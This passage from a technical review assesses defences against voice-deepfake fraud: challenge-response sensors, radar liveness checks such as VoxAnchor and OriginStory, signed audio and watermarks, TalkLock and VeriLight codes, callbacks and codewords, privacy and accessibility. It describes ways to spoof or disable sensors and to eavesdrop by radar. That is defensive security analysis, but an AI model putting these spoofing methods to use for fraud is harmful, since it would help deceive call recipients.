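A sensor that emits its own signal, such as a radar or an ultrasonic phone check, can vary that signal at random and check whether the echo changes as it should. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) reports tests of one version, called PyCRA, on radio tags and on magnetic sensors of the kind that measure wheel speed. An attacker has to notice each random change before imitating it, and every circuit takes time to respond. PyCRA looks for the attacker's mistakes during this delay. A "confusion phase" weakens the sensor's signal for a while so that the attacker takes longer to notice the change.

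Shin, Son and colleagues (2016) bypassed PyCRA completely in *Sampling Race*. They built its checks into a real medical drop counter and beat them with a cheap microcontroller and a few crude electrical parts. The attack works because a digital sensor only takes readings at intervals. If the attacker's circuit reacts between two readings, the sensor records no delay. Shin and colleagues concluded that no robust and general defence against such spoofing existed at the time.

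Radar is better suited to this kind of defence than a drop counter, because a delay looks like extra distance. If an attacker's device returns an echo τ seconds late, its source appears farther away by

Δ*d* = *c*τ / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light. A delay of 10 billionths of a second would put the false throat 1.5 metres too far back, which VoxAnchor's radar could easily detect. An attacker who knows the next chirp can compensate for the delay, which is why *Who is in Control?* proposes random challenges for car radars. Han and colleagues mention radar challenges only as future work, so nobody has measured how they would affect VoxAnchor's accuracy or its 50-centimetre range.

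Even perfect timing would show only that a real surface at the right distance reflected the chirp. A vibrating device stuck to someone's throat is such a surface, so it passes the test. Shoukry and colleagues assume that the attacker can't tamper with the object the sensor measures, writing of heart monitors that "the heart cannot (we hope) be modified", but in speech fraud the person in front of the sensor may be the attacker.

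Sensors that emit nothing, such as magnetometers and accelerometers, have no signal of their own to vary. *NoiSense* (2017) suggests placing a separate device between the sensor and whatever it measures, to add a random change to the physical quantity. Old sensor data then fails because it doesn't contain the new change. For a patch on the jaw, the device could be a tiny motor that adds a random buzz. An attacker who measured the buzz could eventually learn to imitate it. The wearer would also have to put up with the buzzing.

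### When the sensor gives no reading

A sensor may give no usable reading on a genuine call because a patch comes loose, a battery runs out or the caller leans back in their chair. If this happened on 10% of genuine calls and the two illustrative checks rejected all of them, the share of genuine callers turned away would rise from about 4% to 13.6%. Few companies would accept this, and the obvious compromise is to rely on audio alone whenever the sensor fails.

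The attacker then only has to make the sensor fail. In the illustration, the share of fakes that get through rises from 1% to 20%, and a clip tuned to pass the audio detector gets through almost every time. Making the sensor fail may take no skill, because VoxAnchor becomes unreliable if the speaker moves back. If a company responds to a missing reading by calling the director back on a number it already has, the attacker gains nothing by causing one.

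### What a fair test would include

Most published evaluations attack one channel at a time. A fair one would let the attacker choose the sound *x* and the physical signal *m* together, and try to

maximise the smaller of *s*(*x*) − *t* and *q*(*x*, *m*) − *u*,

where *s* is the audio detector's score, *q* is the score for agreement between sound and sensor, and *t* and *u* are the thresholds. The attack succeeds if the result is zero or more. An attacker who optimises only the sound may spoil the match with the sensor and look easier to stop than they are.

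Researchers testing such an attack should fix both thresholds beforehand and state what the attacker knows. One attacker should have the trained parameters, and another should have bought the same device and tested it at home. Changing the stored data directly, as Gopalakrishnan and Hailes did, helps estimate the worst case, but some attacks should reach the sensor physically. The genuine speech should come from new people in new rooms, with the same noise and movement as the attacks. The test should also include the fallback rule, because an attack that disables the sensor succeeds if the system then accepts the audio.

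The results should show how many fakes pass both checks, and how many pass the sensor among those that had already passed the audio detector. They should also give the worst attack method and the worst-protected user, which an average can hide. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate *p* that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

which gives roughly 3/*n*. Supporting the claim that fewer than 1% of attacks get through therefore takes about 300 independent failures. The hundreds of failed video forgeries against the helmet don't meet that standard, because they involved only five people.

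## Can physical checks protect phone calls and recordings?

A sensor can check speech only if it is where the speaker is. Someone who answers a scam call or finds a clip online has only the audio, so a physical check helps them only if the speaker's device took a physical measurement during the speech and sent proof of it with the audio.

### From the microphone to the listener

Suppose a finance director says "I did not approve the transfer" into a microphone, and a radar beside it senses the movement of her throat. The device checks whether the sound and the movement match. VoxAnchor, a system built by Han and colleagues, can do this at close range if nobody has tampered with the sensor.

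The device then has to link the result to this particular recording, because a message containing only "live human" could be attached to any other recording. It can calculate a digest of the audio, add the result and the time, and sign all three with its secret key.

A digital signature covers the exact data in a file, so someone has to sign the file again after every compression or change of format, as Schwartz, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Combating Falsification of Speech Videos with Live Optical Signatures*. MP3 compression alters nearly every sample, even if nobody can hear the difference, so the signature check fails just as it would if someone had changed the words.

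A calling app can compress speech and then sign the compressed packets. This works if the packets arrive unchanged, but phone networks often convert speech from one codec to another on the way. Signatures also use bandwidth. A common type is 64 bytes long, so one per second adds 512 bits per second, or about 4% of a call at 12 kilobits per second. Signing every 20-millisecond packet would add 25.6 kilobits per second, more than twice as much as the speech itself. Signing a whole second at a time uses less bandwidth, but in the simplest design, one lost packet prevents the entire second from being verified.

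Engineers design audio watermarks, which are faint patterns in the sound, to survive compression. But Pal, Juvela and colleagues (2026) report in *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech* that these watermarks frequently fail when speech passes through modern neural software.

A watermark that survives heavy editing also survives a forger's edits. If a forger cuts "not" from the director's sentence, the sound on both sides of the cut still carries a valid "human" mark. The watermark would need a running count to reveal the gap, but that would also trigger an alarm when a producer trimmed a cough. Content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin, can accommodate honest edits if each editing program signs a record of its changes. Listeners then have to trust every program in the chain, and a single program that doesn't support the system breaks the chain.

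Finally, the listener's phone or browser has to find the proof, check it and show the result in its own interface, since anyone can add a green tick to a video.

### What a missing mark proves

Few genuine recordings have such a mark today, so a missing one says little about whether a recording is fake. If *p* is the share of recordings that are fake, *m* is the share of genuine ones that reach the listener with a valid mark, and no fake has one, then

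P(fake | no mark) = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)].

| Genuine recordings with a valid mark | Chance that an unmarked one is fake, if 1 in 1,000 is fake | The same, if half are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 53% |
| 90% | 1% | 91% |
| 99% | 9% | 99% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 99.9% |

Where fakes are rare, a missing mark is strong evidence of a fake only if almost every genuine recording is marked. The public won't reach that level soon, but one person could. If a company signs every call its director makes, anyone who gets an unsigned call in the director's voice has good reason to hang up.

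The same habit also lets the director switch the device off before saying anything awkward and later deny having said it. Schwartz and colleagues treat a video without an intact signature as untrustworthy, and their work does not cover people who dismiss real footage as fake.

### OriginStory

OriginStory, a project that began at Arizona State University, is trying to build the whole chain. Its leader, Visar Berisha, co-wrote the argument described earlier that audio detectors can never cover every combination of conditions. In 2024 the project was one of the winners of the US Federal Trade Commission's Voice Cloning Challenge, which offered a total of $35,000 in prize money, according to Arizona State University's *ASU researchers develop special microphone to verify human speech* (2024).

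OriginStory's *Authenticating the human origin of voice at the time of recording* describes a device with sensors that measure the vocal folds and the moving parts of the mouth while the microphone records. The device confirms that the sensor and microphone signals have the same origin, then signs or watermarks the audio as "authentically human", and the listener sees an icon. OriginStory calls this "fool-proof evidence" and reports an error rate below 0.004% in validation studies.

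It cites no study for that number and doesn't specify whether the errors were fakes accepted or real people rejected. By the rule of thumb in the previous section, supporting that number would take about 75,000 independent trials without an error. The team's dataset covers about 100 people, including residents of a senior living community, according to Arizona State University's *Grounding media in the human body in the age of AI*. Because clips from the same person aren't independent, thousands of clips from this group don't count as thousands of independent trials.

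Published research supports the principle. Lenz and colleagues, including Berisha, used neck radar to track the vocal folds, but they didn't test whether anyone could fool the radar.

The State Press' *AI or human?* (2025) quotes Berisha in November 2025 describing the device as "something that might clip onto the top of a computer monitor". The university's interview with him describes the first prototypes as separate units that work with Zoom and reports strong results in "controlled settings". In May 2026 OriginStory was still developing its hardware. Berisha and Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, which sells content credentials, wrote in the radio industry magazine RedTech that the hardware could go into microphones, headsets and laptops, and eventually phones. They propose sending the proof as a watermark or through C2PA, a technical standard for content credentials.

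The top of a monitor may be more than 50 centimetres from the user's neck, beyond the range at which VoxAnchor is reliable. OriginStory may work better at that distance, because it also measures heartbeat and breathing and because confirming that someone is talking is easier than checking each word. But no error rates for the clip-on device have been published to confirm this.

A valid OriginStory mark would show that a person spoke, but not who. A scammer who talks into an approved microphone in their own voice would get a valid mark. If software then converts the voice to the victim's, a signature on the original samples will no longer match the audio, but a robust watermark might survive the conversion.

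### Codes that any camera can record

At a public speech, the audience owns most of the microphones, and nobody can make everyone use special hardware. TalkLock, the system presented in *Is this my president speaking?* (Shahid and Roy, 2023), instead uses a phone beside the speaker. The phone listens to the speech and displays proof of its authenticity as a signed QR code that changes every second. Anyone who films the speech with the phone in view also films the codes.

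TalkLock can't sign the sound samples, because someone at the back of the hall records different ones. It signs 150 numbers per second that describe how loudness changes over time and how the energy spreads across frequencies. To cancel the effect of the room, the software treats it as a fixed filter *H*(*f*), so that a recording of the speech *S* is

*Y*(*f*, *t*) = *H*(*f*) · *S*(*f*, *t*).

Dividing each frequency by its value at its loudest moment, *t*(max), removes *H*:

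|*Y*(*f*, *t*)| / |*Y*(*f*, *t*(max))| = |*S*(*f*, *t*)| / |*S*(*f*, *t*(max))|.

In a real hall this is only approximate, because echoes from one moment overlap with the sound of the next. A neural network therefore checks whether the numbers from the recording are close enough to the signed ones.

Each code covers the previous two seconds, so neighbouring codes overlap, and each has a serial number. Reordering the video breaks the number sequence, and a code copied from an older speech doesn't fit the codes around it. Anyone checking the video needs the speaker's public key and a reliable way to confirm whose key it is.

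The paper's abstract gives TalkLock's accuracy as 94.4%, but the average over all the tests was 87.6%. When four people gave live speeches and the researchers swapped the soundtracks of two speeches by the same person, TalkLock was right 85% of the time. If it made errors at that rate when checking each second of genuine speech, an unaltered one-minute clip would trigger about nine false alarms. Applause near the person filming can also make real speech look altered. Schwartz and colleagues report that accuracy fell below 90% when the phone was more than two feet from the speaker.

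Most of the tests used a laptop's loudspeaker instead of a person giving the speech. TalkLock has no liveness check, so it will sign a cloned voice just as it signs a real one. The signature shows only that the phone holding the speaker's key picked up the sound.

An earlier proposal, *WordSig* (2022), would display the spoken words as signed text, with each code also signing the line before it. Shahid and Roy object that speech recognition makes different mistakes at the podium and at the back of the room, and that a transcript stays the same when someone slows a speech down to make the speaker sound drunk. WordSig is still attractively simple, because a viewer can read the signed words and compare them with what they hear. Roy hoped to have TalkLock ready by the start of summer 2024, according to WTOP's *Can this new tech help stop deep fakes from going viral* (2024).

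VeriLight, the system that Schwartz and colleagues built, replaces the flickering QR code with light too faint for people to notice. A small unit films the speaker and projects a changing pattern onto the podium or the wall behind. The pattern describes the speaker's face and the movement of the lips, compressed to 150 bits for each window of a few seconds. An ordinary digest would be useless here, because a slightly different camera angle would change it completely. VeriLight uses a hash that gives similar outputs for similar inputs. If two sets of measurements point in directions separated by an angle θ, the expected share of bits that differ is

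θ / π.

VeriLight's AUROC was at least 0.99 on altered videos, and at least 0.90 when as little as 1.35 seconds had changed. It works with ordinary cameras up to 3 metres away and 60 degrees to one side, but the cameras have to stay still. The light can't carry a full digital signature, so VeriLight uses a shorter code that only a service with the secret key can check.

For speech, the larger problem is that VeriLight protects the picture but not the sound. If a forger changes "million" to "billion" on the soundtrack and leaves the video alone, the face and lips still match the projected pattern. A later system could also encode features of the sound, but the light would then have to carry more data.

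### When the caller sends no proof

Most people who receive a suspicious call will have no physical check available. They can run an audio detector, test the caller, or hang up and call back.

Detectors for calls are already on sale. Biometric Update's *OmniSpeech targets voice deepfake detection market with Zoom integration* describes one that labels each voice on a Zoom call red for fake, green for probably human or yellow for uncertain. Its maker was another winner of the Voice Cloning Challenge. According to University of Maryland's *OmniSpeech Launches Real-Time Voice Deepfake Detection*, the software learns what natural speech is like without examples of known fakes, which is the one-class approach described earlier. Delgado and colleagues' test on realistic calls gives a better idea of what to expect. Their detector missed nearly a quarter of the fakes played through a loudspeaker.

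A spoken challenge can ask the caller to do something that software does badly, such as whisper or sing. But developers can fix whatever weaknesses these tests expose. In his university interview, Berisha recalls a job interviewer who exposed an applicant's face-swapping filter by asking the applicant to pass a hand in front of their face. He says the trick no longer worked two months later. This is a single story about video, and a measured success rate for voices would be much stronger evidence. Real-time voice conversion has an extra advantage against such tests because a live person hears the request and can try to follow it.

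Asking for a secret avoids this problem. If a family picks one of 1,000 words at random, a stranger's first guess has a 0.1% chance of being right, however good the cloned voice is. The family dog's name is a much weaker secret because it may be on social media. Pogorelec (2026), in *Product showcase*, describes an app called Trust Onion that changes the codewords regularly, which limits the damage if someone overhears one, but she doesn't report a trial of it. The main difficulty is probably getting a frightened parent to ask for the codeword.

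A recipient can check a caller's identity without judging the voice by calling back on a number they already have. To pass this check, a fraudster would need control of the real person's phone line, which better speech software doesn't provide. Berisha began OriginStory after reading about an Arizona mother whose caller claimed to have kidnapped her daughter. The girl was safe, and a call to her phone might have ended the scam, but if she hadn't answered, her mother could have taken that as a sign that the kidnapping was real. Calling back also fails if the fraudster has taken over the number, or if the victim uses a number that the caller supplied.

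The case for calling back is based on how phones work, and the only evidence for it here is an anecdote. It is still the best of the three options for a large payment, because it takes only a few minutes and doesn't become less effective as fake voices improve. A company should call back every time, because if it does so only when a detector flags a call, up to a quarter of fakes could go unchecked.

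A caller can also prove their identity without any evidence about the voice. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that Zoom's business customers can now use World ID. Users must first have their face and irises photographed by a device called an Orb. Berisha, who has a rival product to promote, objects that enrolling once can't confirm that a real person is present throughout a call.

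With a recording found later, there may be nobody to ring. Forensic voice examiners often compare it with a known sample of the suspected speaker and report a likelihood ratio,

LR = P(similarity | same speaker) / P(similarity | different speakers).

A good clone can raise this ratio, because neither half of it accounts for the possibility that software copied the speaker's voice. An examiner therefore has to judge separately whether the speech is synthetic. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) describes a test of that judgment in the Czech Republic, where only three examiners routinely did this kind of casework. Two of them took part, which is enough to show how an expert can go wrong but too few to estimate an error rate for the profession. With so few examiners, a recording in a court case might be checked this way, but most clips on social media won't be.

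### What a sensor costs its user

The *RedTech* article says makers could add OriginStory's sensor economically, but gives no price. The microphone is also of little use to a buyer until other people's phones and apps can read the mark. OriginStory wants manufacturers and service providers, rather than users, to carry most of the burden, but a manufacturer has little reason to add a sensor before those apps exist.

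Privacy may be a bigger obstacle. OriginStory said in its 2024 document that its body signals are "not personally identifiable". But VocalPrint and WavoID, both described earlier, recognised people from the same kind of throat vibration, so the raw signals can identify someone. Berisha later made a more useful promise, that the device processes everything itself and no raw biometric data leaves it. An employee with the device on their monitor would still have to trust the maker to keep that promise for signals such as heartbeat and breathing, which are health data.

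A radar can also pick up speech from objects. Another group named earlier, Han and colleagues, whose eavesdropping system is called mmSpeech, modelled an object in the path of a sound as a weight on a spring. It vibrates with amplitude

*X*(ω) = *F*₀ / √[(*k* − *m*ω²)² + (*c*ω)²],

where ω is the frequency of the sound, *F*₀ its force, and *m*, *k* and *c* the object's mass, stiffness and damping. At high frequencies the mass dominates, so light objects preserve more of the speech. The best material they tried was plastic film with an aluminium coating, the stuff of snack bags. With recordings playing through a loudspeaker, the reconstructed speech scored 0.80 out of 1 for intelligibility.

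Their attacker has to get a suitable object into the room beforehand. But a radar on a monitor would already be in the room, facing a desk where people eat lunch. Muting the microphone wouldn't switch it off. Limiting how often the radar takes readings would help. Lenz and colleagues' radar took 2,000 readings a second, which can follow vibrations only up to 1,000 hertz, whereas the sounds that matter most for understanding speech lie between 500 and 4,000 hertz. A hardware limit would be more reassuring than a software one, which an update could remove.

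### People without a standard voice

Lenz and colleagues didn't collect demographic data, and they excluded anyone with a diagnosed speech or respiratory disorder, so their results don't show how often the radar would fail for people with such conditions. People whose larynx has been removed have no vocal folds to measure. Many speak with a buzzing device held against the neck, which a check for natural throat vibration might well mistake for an attack. A bank that used such a check would need another way to verify these customers, one as hard to abuse as the sensor.

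Other people speak through software by choice or necessity. A newsletter, Voice AI Space (2026), cites a Boston Globe story about Jack Edwards, a former broadcaster who has apraxia, a condition that disrupts the planning of speech movements, and uses a clone of his own voice. Even if an audio detector correctly labeled his speech synthetic, a bank would be wrong to hang up on him for that reason. The *RedTech* article suggests that radio networks could use OriginStory to enforce "human-only" policies, but a strict policy would keep Edwards off the air. A signature from him would be more useful to his listeners than a sensor because it could show that he had approved the words.

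Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required labels on many synthetic voices, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. Companies that provide speech generators must put a machine-readable mark in the output, and those who use them to make deepfakes must disclose it. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the mark, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Unmarked speech can still be fake, because fakes made before August need no label, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* notes, and criminals will ignore the rule.

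The law can also apply to people who deceive nobody. Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* reports that the European Commission's draft guidelines in May applied the deepfake rules even without intent to deceive. The Commission replaced that draft in July. If the final version keeps the same interpretation, a European broadcaster in Edwards's position might have to label his own voice.
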